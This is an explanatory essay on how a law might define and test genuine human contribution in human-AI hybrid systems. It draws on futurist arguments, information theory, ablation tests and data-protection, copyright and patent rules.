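# Defining and verifying genuine human contribution in human-AI hybrid systems

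## Why anyone would need to tell a real hybrid from a nominal one

A human-AI hybrid is a system in which a human and an AI together produce decisions or work. The human may connect to the AI through a brain implant or use an ordinary screen and keyboard. A pure AI operates without any human involvement. Some systems fall between the two because their only human is nominal. A nominal human is officially part of the system, and may be named on its licence, but makes no real difference to what it does.

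The difference would matter under a human-contribution rule, a legal requirement that the human part of a hybrid contribute at least a stated amount or kind of input. No such rule exists, and no country licenses, taxes or subsidises hybrids separately from pure AI. Few writers have discussed how a country might do so. The evidence comes from neighbouring fields: brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from a brain and pass them to a machine), experiments on people working with AI, information theory, theories of causation, and existing law.

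The idea comes from an argument, at least twenty-five years old, over whether people can keep up with AI by joining themselves to it. Optimists and pessimists both need a way to find out whether the person or the AI is doing the thinking in a joined system.

### A firm with an implant

An imaginary firm designs footbridges. One of its partners, Ruth, has a brain implant with a wireless link to an AI. A town commissions a bridge, the AI designs eight candidates, Ruth picks one, and the AI turns it into drawings.

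The firm could run in two ways. In the first, Ruth rejects three of the eight candidates because she expects the town to hate them, moves a ramp because she has walked the site and knows which bank the wheelchair users come from, and then picks one. In the second, the AI ranks all eight and sends the top one to her implant for approval, and she approves it, as she always has. A visitor to the office would see the same woman, implant and signature on the drawings either way.

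Ruth's implant is well beyond what a surgeon can fit today. *The Merge*, Vance's story for LIFE magazine, describes Noland Arbaugh, a paralysed man who in January 2024 became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. A robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, so he can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. "The Merge" is Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Arbaugh's device, which lets him operate a computer, is a long way short of that.

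Even so, a game of chess shows the difficulty. Arbaugh can study the board on his laptop, choose a move and make it with the implant. If somebody installed a chess program on the same laptop and let it choose whenever his signal was unclear, the pieces would move just as smoothly, and a spectator could not tell which moves were his.

### The case for joining up

In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking called for technology that would link brains directly to computers, so that machine intelligence would add to human intelligence instead of working against it. Kurzweil (2001) quotes this recommendation with approval in *Response to Stephen Hawking*. Musk gives much the same reason for Neuralink. According to Mint's *From Musk to Meta*, he wants people to keep pace with superintelligent AI systems that might one day go wrong. He has reportedly promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities", as quoted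 in The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026). He also expects the chips to speed up communication between people and AI, according to *ماسك* ("Musk", 2026) from the Moroccan news site Akhbarona. Mint's columnist thinks these visions rest more on conviction than on evidence. Even so, venture capital investment in neurotechnology rose from $293 million to $2.3 billion in a decade.

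James Hughes, a sociologist who favours human enhancement, emphasises who would be in charge. He debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expects an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Hughes thought it more likely that people would extend themselves with AI tools "basically slaved to the core personal identity of meat brains", as Hanson quotes him in *No Third AI Way*. On this view, the AI may do most of the work, but the hybrid is still human because that work serves one person's identity and aims.

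Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, gave the most developed version of the argument for merging with AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He argues that AI will end up far ahead of humans because it improves quickly and they improve slowly. Even if AI does not kill everyone and no totalitarian government captures it, people would have no say over the future and would live more or less as pets. Competition would make matters worse, because people who handed all their decisions to machines would beat those who did not. If some superintelligence is going to run the world regardless, Buterin would rather it were a human one, and merging with AI might lead to that. He says he is uncertain, and would like people to explore about ten paths at once.

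Advocates also know they are short of time. The 2023 post *We have to Upgrade* put useful upgrades to the human mind about fifteen years away and the loss of human control about six, with wide error bars on both. It also set out a modest hope for the eventual human role, which would be something like that of the amygdala, a small, old part of the brain involved in emotion, beneath a vast new layer of machine cortex.

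### Why competitors would drop the human

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, replied that if you want to fly from New York to London as fast as possible, you build a plane without putting a live bird inside and looking for ways it can help. He expects human brains to be of as little use to AI systems as the bird would be to the plane, and he adds that the pressures that lead firms and governments to adopt AI would also lead them to remove the human.

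In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains, compares the processing rates of a human brain and a hypothetical handheld machine. He puts the brain at 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 100 billion neurons with about ten thousand connections each, and at most ten signals per second from each connection. A machine that stored one bit on every atom and switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. If the two were joined, the brain would do roughly one part in 10²⁴ of the processing. De Garis told VICE that adding a single grain of such matter to a newborn's brain would leave a baby that is "no longer human". He predicts that people who oppose building these machines would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and a machine with no human in it.

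The number is weaker evidence than it seems. De Garis expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, and nobody has built his machine. He also notes that the supercomputers of his day had nearly reached the brain's processing rate but were still far from intelligent. Moreover, doing little of the processing doesn't mean having little say in the decision, just as a lorry driver supplies almost none of the power that moves the lorry but still determines where it goes.

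The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion, although he favours direct links between brains and computers. He thinks these links are inevitable but will let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades, until around the middle of this century. After that, he says, the hybrid brain will be "99.999…% nonbiological", a point he credits to the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the biological portion will be "pretty trivial". Kurzweil does not mind this, because he argues that all the new intelligence descends from human intelligence and so the result is still the next step of the human-technology civilisation.

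A regulator could not use descent from human thought as the test for a hybrid, because every AI trained on human writing would pass and a human-contribution rule would exclude none of them. Buterin comes close to this problem when he replies to Wiblin that today's AI is already a plane built around a bird, because developers train it on text and video that people made.

The researcher Carl Shulman allows even less time than Kurzweil. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he gives enhanced humans "a few weeks or months" of keeping up once AI is doing the research that improves AI. He expects the AI half of a cyborg to improve at that pace while the brain stays much the same, until the pair is "basically" an AI system. He also disputes the engineering premise behind Musk's hopes. He thinks a faster connection to the brain would help little, because the bottleneck is how fast people think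 and an AI that is trying to help you will understand what you mean from ordinary speech. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that screens already pump information from the internet into the brain.

How much of this is right depends partly on the design of the link, which nobody can yet settle. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for handling advanced AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) think that an extension built on the brain's own architecture and merged with it gradually might leave a person roughly human-like with the same values, but that a link to software very unlike a brain might not. They count merging among the more promising medium-term options, though they expect any biological part to slow down the rest.

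The other question is whether some important kind of work goes better with a human in it. Buterin suggests politics in the broad sense, including alliance, deception, signalling and the other things human brains evolved to handle. Unlike flight, he says, intelligence is hard to specify, so the human in a hybrid may contribute something even if the bird in the analogy would not. But he concedes that this may hold only in the short term, and that he does not know how competition would affect it later.

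The argument applies to Ruth's firm even if the difference is far smaller than 24 orders of magnitude. If waiting for her adds a day to each bridge, and a rival does not wait, her colleagues have a reason to stop waiting. They may still keep her on because some clients like to see an engineer, which would make her a nominal human even without a law requiring one.

### Reserving work for humans

Hanson describes the chip in the brain as a "third way" that many people hope for, an alternative to both ems and ordinary software taking all the jobs. He thinks this hope is mostly false. In his view, who gets the work depends on whether ordinary brains are more productive at it than artificial hardware, and it mostly doesn't matter whether that hardware sits in a distant data centre or inside somebody's skull. Factories can make hardware very quickly, and it can eventually run faster than a brain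 on less energy. Humans grow slowly, think at a limited speed, and are fragile and expensive. People keep the work only where the hardware is very bad at it. Hanson accepted that it was when he wrote, but he did not expect that to last.

He allows one exception. If the world's governments cooperated closely enough, they could reserve certain work as "officially human jobs", even where machines would do it far better. Wiblin raises the same possibility when he asks whether anyone can "ban the pure AGI and insist on the AI-human hybrid" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task). He says this would be hard to do.

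In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described what such coordination might involve. His scenario starts with uploads, which are human minds scanned from brains and run as software. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Competitive uploads then begin to pay for functions they used to perform themselves, renting modules for arithmetic and language instead of keeping those abilities. Eventually they hand even personal decisions to "certified executive-modules" that scan the owner's goals and manage the owner's affairs. Some uploads prefer to keep their own faculties, much as a hobbyist prefers to grow vegetables, but they are less efficient, and the others outcompete them over time.

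The result could be a rich, busy, technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare matters, because none of the remaining arrangements of modules is conscious. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on a chip, so he does not object to silicon itself. He also admits that this outcome might not happen. Perhaps a mathematics module works well only beside a language module made to fit it, so that the most efficient bundle is about the size and shape of a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of that.

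If outsourcing does win by default, Bostrom rejects trying to prevent outsourcers from appearing, because some people alive now would happily outsource everything for an advantage, and keeping new types from emerging might require a frozen society in which nobody may experiment. The alternative is to change the incentives. A ban on outsourcing would do this crudely and sacrifice efficiency, since outsourcing is, by assumption, the most efficient way to do many productive tasks. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize the kinds of mind worth keeping. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, and the authorities could set the tax high enough for the valued minds to thrive.

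Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who care about the survival of valued minds would pay for it themselves. The outsourcers may grow powerful enough to rob everyone else or to influence legislation in their favour. Values may change from one generation to the next. The survival of valued minds is also a public good, so each person who wants it has a reason to leave the expense to others.

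A single country could not sustain the policy either. If it taxed its most productive arrangements, countries that did not would outgrow it, and the selection it had suppressed at home would return at the level of states. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could sustain the policy. This is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. He warns that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he does not claim that the outsourcers are the most likely future.

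Bostrom was writing about uploads and consciousness, but the same economics applies to Ruth, who designs footbridges. She can outsource the drawing, then the ranking, then the choice, and her firm gets faster at each step.

### What the policies would have to measure

Each of these policies requires someone to establish what the human contributes. To enforce a ban, an inspector must decide whether Ruth has outsourced her designing. To collect a tax, officials must also decide how much she has outsourced, since a partner who hands over the drawing but keeps the choice should presumably owe less than one who hands over both. To pay a subsidy, they must decide who qualifies, and applicants will exaggerate their contribution. Hanson's officially human jobs need the same finding. His remark about location rules out the easiest proof, because an inspector who finds an implant in Ruth's head learns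 where some of the hardware is but not who chose the bridge. A world government would have more power to punish cheats but the same trouble spotting them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pure AI can design a footbridge for 100, and that Ruth's firm can do it for 130 with Ruth really working. A tax of 40 on pure AI raises its cost to 140, so the hybrid wins, as Bostrom would want. Now suppose a third firm pays somebody 2 per bridge to approve whatever its AI proposes. If the tax office accepts that firm as a hybrid, its designs cost 102 and it undersells both competitors. The tax has then created a job approving the AI's proposals without protecting any human thinking.

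Fines help only to the extent that the test is accurate. If an audit catches the nominal firm 20% of the time, the fine must exceed 140 before Ruth's firm is cheaper on average. But audits also fail some real hybrids. If one in ten real hybrids fails and pays the fine, the fine must exceed 280 for Ruth to be cheaper than the nominal firm and stay below 100 for her to be cheaper than the taxed pure AI, so no fine works. The government could raise the tax to about 60, which would make every bridge more expensive, or it could find a better test. If the audit caught half of the nominal firms and still failed one real hybrid in ten, any fine between 70 and 100 would work.

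Bostrom comes nearest to describing a test, in a passage about how future minds might prove their good qualities to one another. He imagines auditing firms that verify "through direct inspection" that a client has the attribute it claims, but he does not say what the auditors would look at. Buterin gives a reason to expect false claims. He says that when he writes that something is a good thing to do, people around Ethereum tend to redescribe whatever they were already doing as a step towards it. They do this without any reward, and a tax break would give them a stronger reason to do it.

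### Bits, counterfactuals and ablation

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If Ruth picks one of eight equally likely bridges, her pick carries 3 bits, because three such questions can single it out (log₂ 8 = 3). An approval that is always given carries 0 bits, because anyone could have predicted it. In both versions of the firm, nearly all of the many millions of bits in the finished drawings come from the AI, which is one reason people disagree about what should count as a contribution.

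A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If Ruth had picked another candidate, the town would have got another bridge." This claim is true in the first version of the firm. In the second, whether it is true depends on what the AI would do if she refused, and since she never refuses, no one can tell from the firm's records.

Ablation tests counterfactuals by experiment. AI researchers use the term for switching off part of a system to see what changes. An ablation test on Ruth's firm would remove or replace her input and measure the effect on the bridges. An examiner might rerun two hundred past commissions, using a fixed "yes" to the AI's first choice as the substitute input. Many of the bridges would change in the first version of the firm, but none would in the second, provided the AI's rankings are repeatable.

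The method can miss a human contribution that is real but rare. Suppose Ruth approves nearly everything but stops one dangerous bridge in a thousand. Two hundred reruns would have about an 82% chance of showing no difference, in which case the examiner would classify her as a nominal human.

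## What could count as a contribution

An ablation test defines contribution as a change in the result, and by that definition the Ruth who stops one bridge in a thousand contributes almost nothing. If the legal test were whether she could have stopped a bridge, or whether the town's bridges are safer because of her, she would pass easily. Lawmakers have at least six definitions to choose from, and each would admit hybrids that another would exclude.

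### Six definitions

*Presence* is the easiest criterion to check. It requires that a human belong to the system and be on duty while it runs. Suppose a firm hires Tom to sit in the office while its AI designs bridges and sends out the drawings. His login only lets him view the designs. The firm passes a presence test but fails a test of *authority*, which requires that a human be able to change or stop a result before it takes effect.

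So the firm gives Tom, a qualified engineer, a button to reject any design he dislikes, and promises to honour his decisions. In four years he has never opened a file. He now has authority, but he fails a test of *causal difference*, which requires at least some results to differ from what they would have been without him.

Tom can also change the results without opening a file. He rolls a die for each bridge, and when he gets a six, he presses the button and the AI sends out its second choice. Tom now changes the result for about one bridge in six. If the AI ranks its options well, his changes make the results slightly worse, so he fails a test of *improvement in quality*, which compares the results with and without the human.

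By using the die, Tom also gets some credit for *information supplied*. This definition requires the human to supply at least a stated amount of the information in the output. A choice made for no reason can still be hard to predict, so a one-in-six chance of rejection supplies about 0.65 bits per bridge.

A surveyor who walks the riverbank and types in four hundred measurements has a better claim to have contributed information. Every bridge design depends on her figures, but she leaves before the AI starts work, so she has no authority over the bridge. It is also debatable whether the information is hers, because she measured what was already there and a drone could have done the same.

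By contrast, the version of Ruth who stops one bridge in a thousand would fail almost any threshold for information. Her decisions carry about 0.011 bits each, or 11 bits over a thousand bridges, compared with 3,000 bits if she picked one of eight equally likely designs every time. But if the bridge she stopped would have collapsed, she may be the most valuable person in the firm, and she passes on quality.

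A quality test requires someone to decide what makes a bridge good. If the scorer counts only cost, Ruth loses marks for moving the ramp to suit wheelchair users. She also passes only if she and the AI together do better than the AI alone, so a better AI could make her fail even if her work stays the same.

The last definition is *choice of goals*. Suppose the firm's owner writes a page in January asking for cheap, step-free bridges that spare old trees, and then spends the year abroad and out of contact. She meets this definition because the AI works toward goals she chose, though she fails the definitions based on presence and on authority over any particular bridge.

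### What the rule is for

People who want to keep human values in charge should care most about goals. The owner abroad may be enough for them, provided that the AI follows her page faithfully and the page really is hers. But a single page leaves most choices open, and the AI has to fill them in. She may also have asked the AI to draft the page and then signed it, which is what Tom does, only earlier in the process. One way to check is to ask whether the firm would have built a different bridge if she had cared about views and not trees. Authority is a useful backstop, because a person who has it can correct a result she never wanted.

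Counting the owner's input as a contribution works much worse if the purpose is to keep income with humans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred firms employ fifty engineers each, so they pay 5,000 people. If each firm keeps only an owner who writes one page a year, a hundred people collect the money, although human values may guide the firms as much as before. Presence is the weakest definition, but it serves this purpose better because Tom receives a salary even if he does no real work.

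But if the only aim is to give people an income, the government could tax the AI and send them the money without making them go to an office. A contribution test is worthwhile only if lawmakers want people to earn their income by being needed. They might want that because workers whom a firm needs can bargain with it, while people on an allowance depend on whoever pays it. Improvement in quality is then the natural definition of contribution, since it identifies the people whose departure would hurt the firm.

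Bostrom worried about an economy with no conscious minds in it. A rule meant to prevent this would mainly count minds, and Tom and the owner abroad would each count as one. Contribution would matter only indirectly, because a mind that does useful work needs less subsidy to survive.

It would also matter which part of the human did the work. An implant could read how Ruth's visual system reacts to each design while she watches television, and use the reactions to choose a bridge. Her brain would supply information that changes the results and perhaps improves them, without her noticing. She would be conscious only of the television, and the firm could later replace that part of her brain with an unconscious device that reacts the same way.

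### Decisions about people

Legislators have already written tests of human involvement, mainly to protect the people a decision affects. These tests serve different purposes from the three above, but they show what happens when a firm has a reason to exaggerate the human's role.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A firm whose decisions fall under none of these exceptions has a reason to add a person to the process. If judges took "solely" literally, adding almost anyone would be enough to avoid the restriction.

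European judges have been stricter. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who could not get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the factors in her score, and it argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case was concerned that, under this argument, the agency would owe her no explanation and the lender would have none to give. The CJEU addressed this by treating the score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

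This is close to a test of causal difference. If refusals follow the score nearly every time, the person at the bank is probably not deciding much, though frequent agreement can also mean that the score is good. If a score were right 99 times in 100, for example, a diligent loan officer who catches every error would still have a 37% chance of never disagreeing with it in a hundred cases. Her record would then be identical to that of a colleague who follows the score without reading the files.

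In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber claimed that a risk team in Kraków investigated every suspected fraud by hand. The judges found nothing to show that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. They had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence. The existence of a team did not persuade the court, but records of conversations that changed outcomes might have.

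A far larger fine against Uber in 2026 is less informative about token reviewers. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine was for a "complete absence of human intervention", as the French regulator CNIL explained in *Automated decisions* (2026), so the case did not depend on how much intervention would have been enough. Uber has appealed and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*.

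The Dutch authority had already published guidance on that question in July 2025. It wants human intervention to serve a practical purpose, not just a symbolic one, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Assessors must also consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, as Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* notes. This is sensible because a reviewer who sees only what the AI saw has little basis for disagreeing with it, whereas Ruth can draw on having walked the site.

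Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on a position for amending the regulation, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations could start only after the European Parliament had settled its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in recruitment, from 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises firms that this oversight must be substantive, and that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to satisfy the GDPR either.

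The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister declare by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

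The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and made it easier for firms to automate decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Firms may now make most automated decisions if they tell the people affected, let them object and provide human intervention on request. These duties don't apply when human involvement is meaningful, so firms still gain by overstating what their people do.

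*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, proposes criteria for telling the difference. The human reviewer should look at a decision while there is still time to change it, and have the discretion and authority to do so. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's limits and must take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the firm should record what the reviewer did. A manager who reads an automated report of an employee's lateness and then decides to issue a warning meets the standard.

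If the ICO judged bridges the same way, Tom would fail with or without his die. The surveyor would also fail, because entering data does not count. The Ruth who stops one bridge in a thousand would pass if she really reviewed the other 999. The owner abroad would fail, because the ICO gives no credit for designing a system long before it makes its decisions.

The ICO does credit advance instructions in one case. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the ICO treats the human as having made the decision. The list of cards determines every outcome in advance, whereas a page about cheap bridges and old trees determines very few.

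Parliament chose a weaker test for the intelligence services in the same section of the Act. Their decisions are not "entirely" automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so Tom's reject button would meet this test even though he never used it.

The ICO's consultation on its draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and it planned to publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. The code should take effect in 2027 at the earliest. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* still described it as forthcoming.

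California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses already using it for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A business falls outside the rules if its human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

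An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that part. The rules now depend on how the reviewer works, so a bank would probably fall outside them if its clerk studied every credit score and the rest of the file, even if the clerk always ended up following the score. The CJEU might still treat the score as an automated decision, because it looked at how often the score settled the outcome.

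### Authors and inventors

Copyright and patent law are more concerned with where a work's content comes from. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that an author may use AI as an assistant but not as a stand-in. A human must have "determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). An applicant can meet this requirement by giving the AI her own work, if people can still perceive it in the output, or by creatively arranging or modifying what the AI produced.

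Prompts alone are not enough for copyright protection with current tools. According to the reasoning quoted in HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and users do not control how the system turns those ideas into a picture. The US Copyright Office also observed that the same prompt can produce different outputs. When it asked an image generator for a cat in a robe reading a newspaper, the picture included details it had not requested, such as a human hand and clothes beneath the robe. Repeated prompting does not help because US copyright does not reward effort for its own sake, as Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) explains.

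This resembles a test of the information a person supplies, but it counts only information about expression. People who mainly choose among outputs therefore get little credit. In the office's view, someone who keeps the output she likes best has accepted the system's interpretation of her request, which does not make her the author of the output. Ruth may determine what the town gets by picking one of eight designs, but that would not make her the author of the drawings.

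The office can also protect part of a work. In 2023 it registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* for its text and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not for the pictures themselves, which came from an image generator. Applicants must disclose any AI material that is more than trivial and briefly describe what the human did. By January 2025 the office had registered hundreds of works on this basis. A tax could similarly apply only to the AI's part of the firm's output, and not to Ruth's. That would avoid classifying the whole firm, although human and AI contributions are harder to separate in a bridge than in a comic.

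Courts have since confirmed that a work needs a human author, but they have not settled how much the human must do. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought copyright in a picture that he said his AI had made by itself. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected his claim in March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler had claimed no human contribution, the judges did not have to decide how much would be enough. The artist Jason Allen raised that question in a 2024 lawsuit over a prize-winning image for which he says he wrote at least 624 prompts.

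The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) requires an inventor to be human and to have conceived the invention, which means having had in mind "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or research plan is not enough, so the owner abroad could not patent anything the AI invented for her. The main evidence of conception is the inventor's ability to describe the invention in detail.

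That evidence can show that an idea is in someone's mind, but not that it began there. Suppose the AI invents a new bearing for footbridges and Ruth studies it until she understands every part. She can now describe it as precisely as if she had thought of it herself. A dated record of who proposed what would be more informative, but the office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors.

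The office also decided not to compare the human with the AI. Its previous guidance, from February 2024, had applied the Pannu factors, a court's test for joint inventors, to people working with AI. One factor requires a person's contribution to be "not insignificant in quality" measured against the whole invention. The new guidance uses that test only to compare humans and treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment. If Ruth works alone with an AI, the office asks whether she conceived the invention, but not how her contribution compares with the AI's. The guidance was still current in March 2026, when Garg and Chagoya Cortés described it in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*.

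Lawmakers who want to keep human values in charge would most naturally define contribution as the choice of goals, but they will find little to borrow from these tests. The ICO, the Copyright Office and the patent office all give little or no credit to someone who only says what she wants. They have good reasons, given what their laws are for, but a human-contribution rule that copied their tests could exclude the owner abroad even if the AI was doing exactly as she wished.

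### If the AI is part of Ruth's mind

All six definitions assume that we can tell where the human stops and the AI starts. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a reason to doubt this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off, much as Inga does after remembering it. They argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, it is part of his mind, even though it is outside his skull.

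Clark and Chalmers compared three people playing the video game Tetris. One rotates the falling shapes in her head, another presses a button to rotate them on the screen, and a third, in the future, uses a neural implant that rotates them as fast as the computer would. Clark and Chalmers thought the cases were similar enough that all three should count as thinking. By the same argument, if the AI in Ruth's implant ranks eight bridges and she chooses the first, Ruth has ranked the bridges. There would be no separate human share to measure, and she could not be a nominal human in a process that took place in her own mind.

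Clark and Chalmers set conditions for counting a device as part of the mind, and Otto's notebook meets them. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads there without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time, though they were less sure that this last condition was necessary. An AI that produces a new design fails the last condition, because Ruth has never considered the design before. Under the trust condition, the more automatically Ruth accepts what the AI sends her, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her mind, but the more she looks to a regulator like someone who approves everything.

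A regulator can avoid the dispute by asking what the biological part does. A pacemaker records how many heartbeats it has triggered, and a cardiologist can read that number without deciding whether the device is now part of the patient. Similarly, an examiner could run an ablation test on the signals from Ruth's brain even if her mind includes the AI.

Whether the answer should matter to the law again depends on the purpose. If the aim is to keep human values in charge, the extended-mind objection has some force. An AI might store Ruth's considered views about ramps as faithfully as the notebook stores the museum's address, and a bridge designed according to those views would reflect her values even if her brain contributed nothing that day. The objection has much less force if the aim is to preserve conscious minds, because Clark and Chalmers were arguing about beliefs and thinking, and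 nobody supposes that Otto's notebook is conscious.

Counting only the biological part as the human contribution could be unfair. Someone whose implant replaces brain tissue lost in a stroke would score lower than a healthy colleague doing the same job in the same way. A regulator could treat a device that restores a lost ability like the tissue it replaces, and count only what goes beyond that as the AI's share. But it would then need a medical judgement of how much ability the person had lost, and firms would have a reason to influence that judgement.

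## Bandwidth: how much the human could have supplied

An examiner who counts only what comes from Ruth's brain can set an upper limit on her contribution before looking at any of her work. Ruth cannot have put more information into a bridge than her link to the AI could carry while she was using it, whether that link is a keyboard or an implant.

### Capacity multiplied by time

As a formula, the limit is:

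*I* ≤ *C* × *T*

Here *I* is the information in the output that came from the human, in bits. *C* is the channel capacity of the link, the most information it can carry reliably, in bits per second. *T* is the time the human had to send information, in seconds. If Ruth's link carries at most 10 bits per second and she uses it for a minute, at most 600 bits of the information in the drawings came from her.

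The AI cannot raise this limit by elaborating on what Ruth sends. If she asks for a step-free bridge, it may produce forty sheets of drawings, but they contain no more information from her than her request did. The rest comes from the AI and its other data. Information theorists call this rule the data-processing inequality.

A link is also no faster than its slowest part. Ruth has to form a choice, her hand or the electrodes have to convey it, and software has to decode it. If she forms choices at 10 bits per second, an implant that could carry 1,000 will still carry only 10 from her.

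The time *T* has to include every period in which the AI received something from the human that it still uses. The owner who wrote a page of goals in January and then went abroad sends nothing in July. A calculation for July alone would give her a limit of zero, even though the AI still uses her page.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. Each character would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7), but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random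 letters. Meister gives a more intuitive version in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*. In the next second the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters, and choosing one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

To check whether the limit is just how fast fingers move, Zheng and Meister looked at people who take in information first and act on it later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he absorbed 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second while his hands did very little. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards reached 17.7 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits per second.

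Some of the rates they collected are higher, including 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second when counting sounds but only about 13 when counting words. A regulator should therefore count the human's input and the system's output in the same way. It would also be safer to set the limit at 50 bits per second than at 10, because too low a limit would fail people who really contributed.

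Two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, argue that the estimate holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information (reported in Xie and Alanwar, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Sauerbrei still called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

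Matt Angle, of the implant company Paradromics, estimates the information in body movement in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle considers 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. Describing a person's posture then takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). This probably overstates how much the person is choosing, since joints move together and are usually close to where they were a tenth of a second earlier. The estimate hardly affects Ruth's case if her contribution consists of decisions about bridges. But if she steered a robot with her whole body, a limit of 10 bits per second might wrongly rule out much of what she did.

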